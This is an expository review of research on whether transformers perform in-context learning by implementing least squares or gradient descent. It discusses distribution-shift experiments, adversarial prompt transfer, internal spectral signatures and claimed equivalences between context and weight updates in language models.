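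A stronger claim would specify how closely the transformer must match OLS and on which prompts. For example, it could say that the two predictions agree to within 0.1 whenever no input is longer than 10 and no label is larger than 20. An attacker could test this by searching within those limits for the prompt on which the transformer and OLS differ most, and a difference above 0.1 would show that the claim is false. This is a better test than transfer because it needs no target value and doesn't depend on which predictor the attacker chooses first.

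Hill, Eyre and Creager reject the OLS claim outright in the title of their paper, *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, which also examines out-of-distribution generalisation. Anwar and colleagues are more careful, writing in the abstract of the published version that there "could be qualitative differences" between what transformers do and the traditional algorithms, and that models with different seeds "may implement different in-context learning algorithms".

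They also acknowledge that their comparison is not mechanistic, which limits what even a decisive result can show. Imagine a transformer whose first ten layers compute the OLS answer by Newton's iteration, and whose last two distort that answer whenever a label is unusually large. Attacks with large labels would fail to transfer between this model and OLS. This failure would correctly show that their outputs differ, but we would have to examine the model's activations to discover that most of it still solves least squares.

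## What do shifts in the data reveal that attacks do not?

An attacker searches for a prompt on which one particular model goes wrong, so the result depends on the search and on that model's quirks. In a distribution-shift test, experimenters decide in advance how the test prompts will differ from the training prompts, for instance by doubling every input. The labels usually stay correct. When they do, OLS makes no error on the standard test bed with 20 or more noiseless demonstrations, so a transformer's error is exactly its disagreement with OLS. However, shift tests measure average behaviour and can miss rare prompts on which a model fails badly.

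### Inputs of a different size

Multiplying every input in a prompt by c, including the query, also multiplies the labels and the correct answer by c. The prediction of a single-layer linear transformer grows by a factor of c³, because the layer multiplies a label, an input and the query together, and its preconditioner, fixed during training, does not adjust to the new scale. The ratio of the prediction to the correct answer therefore grows by a factor of c². On the standard test bed, this ratio averages 0.656, and doubling the inputs raises it to 2.62. The layer's squared error is then more than six times that of always predicting zero.

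*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* uses the same formula to work out which shifts the layer tolerates. Changing the distribution of w does little harm because the prediction is proportional to the labels and, with long prompts, works for any w. Label noise averages out for the same reason. The query can also come from a new distribution if the prompt is long and the demonstrations resemble those in training. But the layer fails under covariate shift, which changes the distribution of the demonstration inputs. The paper concludes that the layer's algorithm is not OLS, although their predictions look similar in other settings.

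More varied training does not solve this. The paper also considers prompts in which each input coordinate has its own random variance λ, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. With very long prompts, the layer multiplies each coordinate of w by aλ, and the best fixed value of a is

E[λ²]/E[λ³] = 2/6 = 1/3

The layer is therefore right only about coordinates with a variance of 3, and on average it predicts a third of the correct answer. Its mean squared error is a third of the error from always predicting zero, and longer prompts cannot reduce it.

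### Standard transformers on rescaled prompts

Garg and colleagues rescaled either w or all the inputs and tested their 12-layer GPT-2 model on prompts with 40 demonstrations. The last column of the table gives the linear layer's average prediction for comparison.

| Factor | GPT-2 error, w rescaled | GPT-2 error, inputs rescaled | Linear layer, inputs rescaled: prediction ÷ correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
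| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 | 5.90 |

As with the linear layer, changing w hurts the GPT-2 model's accuracy less than changing the inputs does. But doubling the inputs hurts the GPT-2 model far less than it hurts the linear layer. An error of 0.043 means the model is typically off by a tenth of the answer's size, or by a fifth if Garg and colleagues also corrected their errors for the larger answers.

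This is good evidence against plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, which diverges when the inputs are too large. With a step size of 2/3, doubling all the inputs would make the error in the direction in which they vary most grow about sevenfold at every step. Newton's iteration with a fixed starting multiple α also diverges. If the transformer runs either method, it must at least partly adapt that method to the size of the inputs.

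The adaptation is incomplete, though, since OLS would have no error anywhere in the table. Small inputs slow gradient descent without making it diverge, so a model with too few layers to finish the iteration would predict values too close to zero when the inputs shrink to a third. The reported errors don't show whether the model's predictions were too small or wrong in some other way.

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* reports harsher tests of the same architecture, in which each input coordinate has a random variance. A model trained on identity covariance did well when these variances averaged 1 but failed when they averaged 4 or 9. An average of 4 corresponds to doubling the inputs, which Garg and colleagues' model handled, but because the variances are drawn from an exponential distribution, the largest of the 20 is then typically about 14. Training on random variances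 helped, although the model was still less accurate than OLS at the largest scale. All the models also became much less accurate on prompts longer than those in training. The paper suggests that their positional encodings may be the cause, because training never updates the encoding of a position that no training prompt reaches.

### Other changes to the prompt

In the rest of their tests, Garg and colleagues kept the average squared length of the inputs at its usual value. In the three tests below, OLS has no error with 20 or 40 demonstrations.

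| Test prompts | Error, 20 demonstrations | Error, 40 demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| All inputs in a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.0014 | 0.00057 |
| Each coordinate has the same sign in every demonstration, but not in the query | 0.062 | 0.004 |
| Query repeats one of the demonstration inputs | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

When all the inputs lie in a 10-dimensional subspace, XᵀX cannot be inverted. This almost never happens in training once a prompt has 20 demonstrations. The model still predicts accurately, so it must handle redundant inputs correctly. When the query is perpendicular to every demonstration input, the model predicts close to zero, as OLS does.

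Noisy labels give a more specific comparison, because the model had trained without noise. With about 20 noisy demonstrations in 20 dimensions, the inputs barely vary along some direction. OLS divides by that small variation, which magnifies the noise, so its error peaks at about 20 demonstrations and falls again with more. The transformer's error has the same peak, although there is none on its training prompts, and the transformer follows OLS closely at other numbers of demonstrations. Gradient descent that stops early would flatten the peak, because it makes little progress along directions where the inputs barely vary. The peak therefore favours a method that runs nearly to convergence, whether or not that method is gradient descent.

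Skewed inputs were harder. Garg and colleagues made the variance along the i-th direction proportional to 1/i², in a random orientation, so that the largest variance was 400 times the smallest. The model matched OLS up to 10 demonstrations, then its error levelled off. The ten lowest-variance directions account for about 3% of the labels' variance, so a method that recovered only the high-variance directions could produce this plateau. Fu and colleagues' transformer did well on stretched inputs, but they had trained it on such inputs.

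Larger models were generally more accurate on skewed inputs and on demonstrations with fixed signs, even when they had gained little on ordinary prompts. Anwar and colleagues' deeper models were no harder to hijack, so a model can evidently move closer to OLS on a wider range of prompts and still be easy to attack.

### Directions missing from training

The shifts discussed so far leave every direction represented in the training data. Hill and colleagues instead split the 20-dimensional space at random into two perpendicular 10-dimensional subspaces, A and B, and trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model on prompts whose inputs all lay in A. They then tested the model on inputs from A, from B and from the whole space. In a second version, the inputs covered the whole space, but every training w lay in A.

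OLS solves all of these problems once it has enough demonstrations. The transformer did well on new prompts from A but much worse on prompts from B or the whole space. Restricting w had nearly the same effect as restricting the inputs. Models trained with w drawn from subspaces of 5 or 15 dimensions also failed outside those subspaces. Training for up to three times as long or changing the weight decay made no appreciable difference.

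To see how the failure develops, Hill and colleagues split each input into its part in A, x_A, and its part in B, x_B, and blended them:

t x_A + (1 − t) x_B

The error rose gradually as t fell from 1 to 0. The blend also changes the size of the inputs, which can affect the error on its own. At t = ½, for example, the blended input is an ordinary full-space input at half its length.

Hill and colleagues also rescaled whole prompts by factors from 0.5 to 10. OLS and ridge regression were almost unaffected, while the error of a transformer trained at a single scale grew rapidly. Another transformer, trained on inputs at one, two and three times the usual scale, degraded much less, so the sensitivity comes partly from training at a single scale.

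They count the gap on ordinary prompts as further evidence, because the error of OLS was several orders of magnitude below the transformer's there too. But in the same comparison, the error of OLS was also several orders of magnitude below that of ridge regression, which uses almost the same formula. Like the precision plateau, this gap rules out exact OLS but is little evidence on whether the transformer approximates OLS.

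### Should we expect a learner to cope with new weights?

When every training w lies in A, OLS is no longer the best method for the training prompts. The Bayes-optimal predictor ignores each input's part in B, which cannot affect the label. If A has 10 of the 20 dimensions, this predictor needs only 10 demonstrations to find w exactly, while OLS still has half of its initial expected error at that point. Hill and colleagues' models used this restriction, and their errors levelled off after about as many demonstrations as A has dimensions, whether that was 5, 10 or 15.

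Now suppose a researcher tests such a predictor on a w from B. No w in A fits the labels, and if the predictor settles for the best fit within A, it treats the labels as noise. With 40 demonstrations, its expected squared error is

10 + 10 × 10/29 ≈ 13.4

compared with 10 for always predicting zero. So a perfect learner of the training distribution would fail this test badly. The failure shows that the transformer did not learn OLS for all of 20-dimensional space, but its training gave it no reason to. Garg and colleagues' model for sparse weight vectors likewise came to resemble Lasso instead of OLS.

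Hill and colleagues also estimated the weights implied by the predictions of a transformer trained this way. The part of these weights in A had an average length of 0.35 and the part in B only 0.04, which is consistent with a learner that excludes B. The absolute lengths are puzzling, since a w drawn from a 10-dimensional subspace typically has a length of about 3.2.

### Should we expect a network to cope with new inputs?

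Restricting the inputs is different because w still comes from the whole space. OLS is then optimal on the training prompts, and its formula also gives the right answer for inputs from B. A Bayesian argument therefore doesn't explain the transformer's errors on those inputs, but the model's architecture partly does.

The network's first matrix turns each 20-dimensional input into a 256-dimensional vector. If every training input lies in A, the training loss does not depend on how this matrix acts on B. Under plain gradient descent, the part of the matrix that acts on B would keep its random initial values. Hill and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales the update for each weight separately, so this part may drift, but not in response to errors on inputs from B. An input from B therefore reaches the attention layers as a more or less arbitrary vector.

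Hill and colleagues built a baseline that projects the test inputs onto A before running OLS, which discards the unfamiliar part of each input. The labels still include whatever that part contributed. On ordinary full-space prompts with 40 demonstrations, the baseline's error is about two thirds of the error from always predicting zero. They found that the transformer's error on blended inputs differed from the baseline's, so the transformer is not simply running OLS on the part of each input that lies in A.

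That answers one defence of the OLS theory but not another. The baseline assumes that the network drops the part in B, whereas an untrained matrix would mix it into the part in A. The attention layers could then still run OLS, but on scrambled inputs. A fairer baseline would pass the test inputs through the trained matrix, keep the components the network uses for inputs from A, and run OLS on those.

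Scrambling does not fully explain the failure either. If all the inputs come from B, a random matrix will almost certainly keep their 10 dimensions distinct, so the labels are still a linear function of the vectors the attention layers receive. Exact OLS would give the right answers on these vectors, because an invertible linear change of the inputs does not affect its predictions. A transformer that fails here is therefore not running exact OLS on them.

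The model might still run a version of the algorithm that works only for inputs of roughly the usual size. When a random vector in 256 dimensions is projected onto any given 10-dimensional subspace, the projection has about a fifth of the vector's length. If the untrained part of the matrix is about as large as the trained part, the layers would receive inputs at about a fifth of their normal size, and Garg and colleagues' model was already inaccurate at a third of normal size. The failure on B may therefore have the same cause as the failure on small inputs.

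The title *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* is right if least squares means applying the OLS formula to every possible input. The experiments don't rule out a least squares method that works only for inputs and weights like those in training.

### A signature of unfamiliar prompts

Hill and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the network. For each prompt, they collected the residual stream vectors at the input positions, just before the final readout, and used a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which these vectors varied most. On prompts from the training distribution, two directions dominated, and they were almost the same for every prompt. On unfamiliar prompts, the variation spread over more directions, which changed from prompt to prompt. Hill and colleagues call the two stable directions a spectral signature.

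They turned this into a detector by measuring how well each prompt's top two directions line up with a reference pair. They fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian to the alignment scores of some familiar prompts and counted how many other prompts fell inside its 95% region, averaging over 20 repetitions:

| Model | Prompts from A inside the region | Prompts from B inside the region |
| --- | --- | --- |
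| Trained on inputs from A | 94% | 19% |
| Trained on the whole space | 91% | 93% |

The second row serves as a control. Prompts from B appear unusual only in the model that was not trained on that subspace, so the signature depends on the model's training data. The 19% figure had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across repetitions.

Better alignment also correlated with lower error. However, Hill and colleagues calculated this correlation on prompts from A and B together. Prompts from B have both worse alignment and higher errors, so the difference between the two groups could produce the correlation by itself. A correlation within each group would be stronger evidence that the signature predicts which prompts have higher errors.

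The signature is weak evidence about which algorithm the model uses. The readout turns the final vector into a single number, so any accurate model can store almost everything the prediction depends on in a few fixed directions, whether it reached the answer by gradient descent or by OLS. When Hill and colleagues kept only the two main directions, the mean squared change in the predictions of the model trained on A was 0.195, which is small compared with a typical squared label of 10. The signature can be used to find where the finished answer is stored and to detect when the model fails to produce it in the usual form.

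### Training on more varied tasks

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how much of the task space the training tasks cover. Each task was defined by a vector w of length 1 in 10 dimensions, so the tasks lay on a sphere. They trained each model on vectors from a cap, the set of all directions within an angle φ of one fixed pole, and then tested it on the whole sphere.

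With small caps, the transformer did well only on tasks from inside the cap. Once φ reached about 120°, it did about equally well on all tasks, including those with vectors almost opposite the pole. Adding noise of variance 0.25 to the labels raised this threshold to about 135°. The threshold was the same for models with 2, 3 and 10 layers and for problems of different dimensions.

The result may seem less impressive in 10 dimensions, where a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere. But the threshold was about the same in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75%.

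The transformer resembles OLS more closely when it is trained on a wider cap. For w inside the training cap, models trained on small caps beat OLS on short prompts because they had learned roughly where to expect w. With φ = 15°, the model was worse than OLS on long prompts. Above the threshold, models performed about as well as OLS at every prompt length, though their error never fell exactly to zero.

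Above the threshold, the transformer generalises better than the Bayes-optimal predictor for its own training data. That predictor assigns zero probability to vectors outside the cap, so at best it uses the nearest vector inside. With φ = 120° and a true w at least 175° from the pole, its squared error is between 0.85 and 1, hardly better than always predicting zero. Raventós and colleagues similarly found transformers using a general method rather than one specialised to a fixed list of tasks. Here, the general method loses little accuracy on the training tasks. OLS and the Bayes-optimal predictor are both exact on those tasks with 10 or more noiseless demonstrations, so the specialised method has an advantage in training only on short prompts.

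The number of distinct training tasks also matters. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models, each on between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Some models failed even on new tasks inside the cap their training tasks came from, and some succeeded only inside it. Others succeeded everywhere, but only if they were trained on enough tasks from a wide cap.

Varied inputs may matter in the same way. When Goddard and colleagues drew the inputs from a cap and w from the whole sphere, they saw a noisier transition at about 105°. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz found that transformers fail when the input distribution changes, and Goddard and colleagues suggest that this happens because the training inputs vary too little.

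They attribute the failures Hill and colleagues found to a lack of similarity, since perpendicular tasks have an inner product of zero. Similarity alone can't explain the failures, because the models above the threshold handled vectors opposite the pole, which have a negative inner product with it. A more important difference is that even a narrow cap contains vectors with some component in every direction, so its training tasks require the model to use all 10 coordinates of the inputs, whereas tasks confined to a subspace teach it to ignore the input components outside that subspace.

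## Does the question carry over to large language models?

Almost every experiment so far used a transformer trained only on regression prompts, usually with a new w to estimate in each one. A language model trains on text and has often learned the task before it reads the demonstrations. If a prompt translates "maison" and "chat" into English and then gives "chien", the examples mostly indicate that the task is translation, and the model has to recall the English word from its training. Evidence that a transformer estimates an unknown w by gradient descent is therefore weak evidence about how a language model recognises a familiar task.

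The hypothesis is also harder to define for large language models. In regression, the theory specifies a linear predictor and a squared error, but for a language model we have to decide which weights the supposed gradient descent updates and what loss it lowers.

### Attention rewritten as a weight update

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) claim in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that a language model implicitly fine-tunes itself on the demonstrations, as if someone had trained its weights on them a little further.

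Their argument starts with an ordinary linear layer. Gradient descent changes its initial matrix W₀ by adding, for each training example, the product of an error signal eᵢ and the input xᵢ. For a new input q, the trained layer outputs

(W₀ + Σᵢ eᵢxᵢᵀ) q = W₀q + Σᵢ eᵢ (xᵢ·q)

The last sum is linear attention with xᵢ as the keys and eᵢ as the values. Dai and colleagues apply the identity in reverse. They drop the softmax and the scaling factor from a language model's attention head, and split its sum into the part from the query's own tokens and the part from the demonstrations. With kᵢ and vᵢ for the keys and values of the demonstration tokens, the head outputs

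(W_ZSL + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

where W_ZSL is the matrix that the head would in effect apply without demonstrations. Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients" and treat the sum as a gradient update.

The algebra is correct for linear attention, but it holds for any keys and values, including those of a transformer with random weights. In real gradient descent, eᵢ comes from a loss; for squared error, it is the step size times (label minus prediction). The identity does not require vᵢ to be an error. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction goes further by specifying weights for which the values are errors. Whether a language model's attention amounts to gradient descent on a useful loss is therefore an empirical question.

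### Demonstrations compared with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues tested their claim on two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, both small by current standards. They used six text classification datasets and up to 32 demonstrations per prompt. For comparison, they fine-tuned the key and value matrices on the same demonstrations in the same order, with one gradient step for each.

| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model |
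| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries that only fine-tuning corrects: share that demonstrations also correct | 86% | 89% |
| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Cosine similarity of attention weights, before → after fine-tuning | 0.34 → 0.44 | 0.36 → 0.43 |
| Rank correlation of attention to the demonstrations | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The first row covers queries that the bare model gets wrong and the fine-tuned model gets right. In the second and fourth rows, random changes or random attention weights score about zero.

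A high score on the first measure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a method whose mistakes were unrelated to those of fine-tuning would still score roughly its own accuracy. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, the smaller model answered 93% of all queries correctly with demonstrations and scored 92% on this measure. The overlap is larger on harder datasets, but that could be only because some queries are easy for any method.

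The accuracies are hard to reconcile with the claim. On SST-2, the smaller model scored 70.5% with neither fine-tuning nor demonstrations, 73.9% after fine-tuning, and 92.7% with demonstrations. If the demonstrations had the same effect as this fine-tuning, the last two accuracies would be equal.

A cosine of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, compared with about 90 for unrelated directions, so the resemblance is real but weak. It may also arise simply because demonstrations and fine-tuning both make the model better at the same task. Any two changes that do so may have something in common, whatever the mechanism. Comparing against a random change doesn't rule this out, because a random change usually improves nothing.

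Dai and colleagues found further support in a new kind of attention, which they designed by analogy with gradient descent with momentum. It adds a decaying sum of earlier values to the usual output. In language models with 350 million parameters, it raised average accuracy on six in-context learning datasets from 51.9% to 54.7%. But they note that it strengthens attention to recent tokens, which earlier research had found helpful for language modelling. That could explain the improvement even if the values aren't gradients.

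### Untrained models as a control

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found problems with the measures and the baselines.

One problem is that Dai and colleagues scaled each attention output to length 1 before computing the changes. Let z be the output without demonstrations. Suppose that demonstrations add a random vector r and fine-tuning adds an unrelated random vector r′, each √3 times as long as z. Both results are then about twice as long as z, and after scaling, the two changes are

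(r − z) / 2‖z‖ and (r′ − z) / 2‖z‖

They share the term −z, which gives them a cosine similarity of ¼. Pure noise of this size would therefore score higher than either GPT model did. Deutch and colleagues don't show that the real changes are this large, but without the scaling, the smaller model's average score fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

The comparison of attention weights has a similar fault. It uses the weights themselves, so two procedures that barely changed them would score close to 1. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes instead.

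They then ran the same tests on models that could not have learned to learn in context. One had entirely random weights, while the other kept only the trained embeddings and layer normalisation. These are the averages over five datasets:

| Model | Similarity of changes in attention output | Similarity of changes in attention weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings and normalisation only | 0.12 | 0.10 |
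| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The similarity in the untrained models must come from something other than learning, perhaps from passing the same text through the same architecture. Training does not increase the similarity for attention outputs. The trained model scores higher on average for attention weights, although most of the difference comes from a single dataset. Deutch and colleagues' statement that untrained models score at least as well is therefore a little too strong for attention weights.

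### The order of the demonstrations

Shen and colleagues distinguish the claim that suitable weights exist from the claim that pretrained models have them, and they argue directly against the second. If in-context learning is equivalent to some algorithm, then reordering the demonstrations must change the predictions of both in the same way.

Full-batch gradient descent gives the same result whatever the order of the demonstrations, because each step averages their gradients, all computed at the same weights. But the outputs of language models do depend on order. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023, eight demonstrations from the news dataset AGNews in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably.

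The same argument applies to OLS, ridge regression and a Bayesian predictor that treats the demonstrations as independent draws from one task. They also ignore order, so none of them can be exactly what a language model computes. A language model could still approximate one of them if order has only a small effect on its predictions. The GPT-2-style regression models come close to OLS on ordinary prompts, even though their causal mask and positional encodings can make their predictions depend on order.

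Stochastic gradient descent can depend on the order of the demonstrations because each gradient uses the weights from the previous step. In the worked example, one pass with step size ½ predicts 4.25 in the original order and 5.13 with the last two demonstrations swapped. With step size 0.1, the predictions are 1.21 and 1.24. The gap shrinks faster than the step size because, for small steps, swapping two of them changes the result approximately in proportion to the square of the step size.

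Shen and colleagues found that in-context learning was also much more sensitive to the order of examples than stochastic gradient descent or Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight. They conclude that it is unlikely to be equivalent even to variants of gradient descent. But the sensitivity of these methods depends on their learning rate, so the comparison can't exclude every version. Deutch and colleagues reply that applying gradient descent sequentially, as Dai and colleagues had done, easily avoids the objection. This is right in principle, but a sequential version would still have to match how much a language model's answers change when the examples are reordered.

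### Fine-tuned copies of LLaMA

Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA-7B's outputs after fine-tuning on a few demonstrations with the original model's outputs when the same demonstrations were in its prompt. They fine-tuned on one to eight demonstrations from each of four datasets, for 200 passes over the data. In some runs they updated all the weights, and in others only the value matrix of one layer, as a guess at where a small internal predictor might be.

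One of their measures counts how many of the ten most likely next tokens two models share. Fine-tuned and prompted models shared fewer than the prompted model shared with itself when the demonstrations came in a different order. Fine-tuning also needed far more data:

| Accuracy after fine-tuning on | SST-2 | AGNews | CB | RTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 examples | 49% | 42% | 39% | 36% |
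| 512 examples | 75% | 69% | 72% | 65% |

Shen and colleagues report that the model reached comparable accuracy in context with only a few demonstrations. They suggest that it recognises the task and uses what it learned in training, which fits the French example.

The token comparison is weaker evidence than the gap in data. When Shen and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with different learning rates and training lengths, most pairs also shared few of their top tokens, even though gradient descent had trained them all. Shen and colleagues also made two hundred passes over eight examples, which risks overfitting, whereas Dai and colleagues took one step per example. The two papers therefore tested quite different versions of the claim.

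Shen and colleagues add that language models' weights don't resemble the theoretical constructions. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, a key matrix for a model of LLaMA's width would be more than 99.99% zeros, and LLaMA's matrices are much less sparse. But the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate all the vectors in a linear transformer's residual stream and adjust the matrices to match, the model computes the same function, but its matrices contain hardly any zeros.

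Their objection about prompt length is stronger. The construction's projection matrix contains a factor of 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations, so the matrix would have to change with N, but a language model's weights are fixed. Softmax attention may partly answer this objection, because it averages values, whereas linear attention sums them.

Shen and colleagues also followed GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, through part of its training. Its ability to learn AGNews in context stayed almost the same while its weights kept changing. If GPT-J runs gradient descent, many different weight settings must implement it.

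### Gradient descent on what?

Part of the dispute arises because researchers use "gradient descent" to mean two different things. Deutch and colleagues point out that von Oswald and colleagues mean gradient descent on a small predictor, such as the 20 numbers in w, while Dai and colleagues mean gradient descent on the transformer's own weights. The gradient for w is a short sum, but computing the gradient for a language model's weights requires a backward pass through every layer.

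In ordinary fine-tuning, the update to layer 5 depends on the layers above it as well as those below, because the error signal travels back from the output. A forward pass cannot send a signal back to earlier layers, so when a model reads its prompt, what happens in layer 5 depends only on the layers below it. Deutch and colleagues call this restriction layer causality.

They designed a version of gradient descent that respects it. Each layer makes its own guess at the next token by passing its output through the model's final readout. The error of this guess then updates the weights of that layer alone. Averaged over six datasets, the results resembled in-context learning more closely:

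| Cosine similarity to in-context learning | Ordinary gradient descent | Layer-causal gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes in attention output | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Changes in attention weights | 0.27 | 0.34 |

These scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues couldn't rule out a less interesting cause for the increase, such as the new method's larger gradients. The layer-causal updates had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.2 with those from ordinary fine-tuning, so the method doesn't work by approximating them.

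The evidence against Dai and colleagues' claim doesn't rule out the other kind of gradient descent. A language model might turn words into useful features in its early layers and then fit a small predictor to them. Shen and colleagues would probably have missed this, because they tested only the value matrices of a middle layer and a deep layer. Testing every subset of weights was computationally infeasible.

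### Context as a patch to the weights

Since 2025, a group at Google has developed another way to describe context as a weight update. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, place the update in the MLP that follows attention, which means that they don't need to drop the softmax. Let a be the attention layer's output for the query without context, a_C its output with context, and W the first matrix of the MLP. They define the patch

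ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying the patched matrix by a gives

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a_C − a) = Wa_C

so the patched MLP, without the context, receives exactly what the original receives with it. For example, if W is the row (3,4), a is (1,0) and a_C is (2,1), the original computes 10. The patch is (7,0), and the patched row (10,4) times a is also 10. In a full transformer, a second correction accounts for the residual stream.

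The equivalence is exact, but it is too general to identify a learning algorithm. It holds for any change in a, whether the context contains demonstrations or a poem, and Dherin and colleagues say that it applies even to an untrained model. They also write the successive patches as steps of gradient descent, but concede that this form is purely algebraic. Any sequence of changes Gᵢ to a matrix W can be written as gradient descent with step size h, where step i uses the loss −trace(GᵢᵀW)/h, but we can write down that loss only once we know Gᵢ.

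The patch also depends on the query, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries. Dherin and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on regression and tried to combine its patches for up to 100 queries into a single patch. As they used more queries, the combined patch came closer to reproducing the context's effect on new queries. This is encouraging, but regression is a favourable case because a single vector w summarises everything useful in the prompt.

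In their more informative experiment, they fine-tuned the MLP of a regression-trained transformer on the same demonstrations. Fine-tuning and the implicit patches lowered the test loss in similar ways, and the two kinds of update pointed in similar directions. The algebra doesn't guarantee these similarities. Comparing against an untrained model, as Deutch and colleagues did, would show how much of the similarity comes from training.

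*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every position in the prompt and to later layers, again with tests on linear regression. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) applied it to two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (2025) and to the older Falcon 7B, all real language models. The researchers removed the prompt and computed a new patch for every token the model generated. With 32-bit arithmetic, the patched Gemma model produced the same token as the original every time. With a less precise number format, agreement fell to 87.5%, but a more stable formula restored it to 100%.

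The prompt in Goldwaser and colleagues' main-text experiment asks for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. It contains no demonstrations, so the equivalence evidently doesn't depend on learning from examples. They caution that compressing context into weights in this way does not imply that a transformer runs such a learning algorithm.

### Regression written as text

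Researchers can get closer to the original question by giving a language model numerical regression problems as text, because they can then compare its answers with those of OLS. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) did this with models including GPT-4 and Claude 3, without further training. Several models rivalled or beat standard methods such as random forests and gradient boosting. On Friedman #2, a nonlinear benchmark, Claude 3 outperformed both.

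They also measured regret, the total extra error a model makes compared with the best fixed predictor in hindsight. Regret grew more slowly than the number of examples, so the average extra error per example shrank as the prompt got longer.

These results show that language models can do more than recognise a familiar task, at least when the examples are numbers. They don't show how the models do it, because a ranking by accuracy has the same weakness as the early comparisons on the standard test bed. OLS on the raw inputs can't fully explain the results on Friedman #2, because that function is nonlinear and a linear predictor can only approximate it.

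GPT-4 and Claude 3 are also several generations old. A newer model that writes out its reasoning could solve the normal equations step by step before it answers. Its prediction would then match OLS, but we couldn't infer from that what its layers compute in a single pass, so for a fair comparison the model has to answer immediately. Language models also write numbers digit by digit, so the bounds on a regression-trained transformer's predictions don't limit the numbers they can give.

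### Altered demonstrations

False labels can help to show whether a model learns a task from its demonstrations or only recognises it. OLS fits whatever labels it receives, so random labels would make its predictions useless. A model that uses demonstrations only to identify the task should hardly be affected. According to Dherin and colleagues, Min and colleagues found in 2022 that random labels did not dramatically reduce language models' performance, but Wei and colleagues later found that larger models do start to learn from switched labels. The effect of altered demonstrations therefore seems to depend on the model's size.

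Neither Dai and colleagues, Shen and colleagues nor Deutch and colleagues used attack transfer in their comparisons. They measured similarity on ordinary demonstrations instead.
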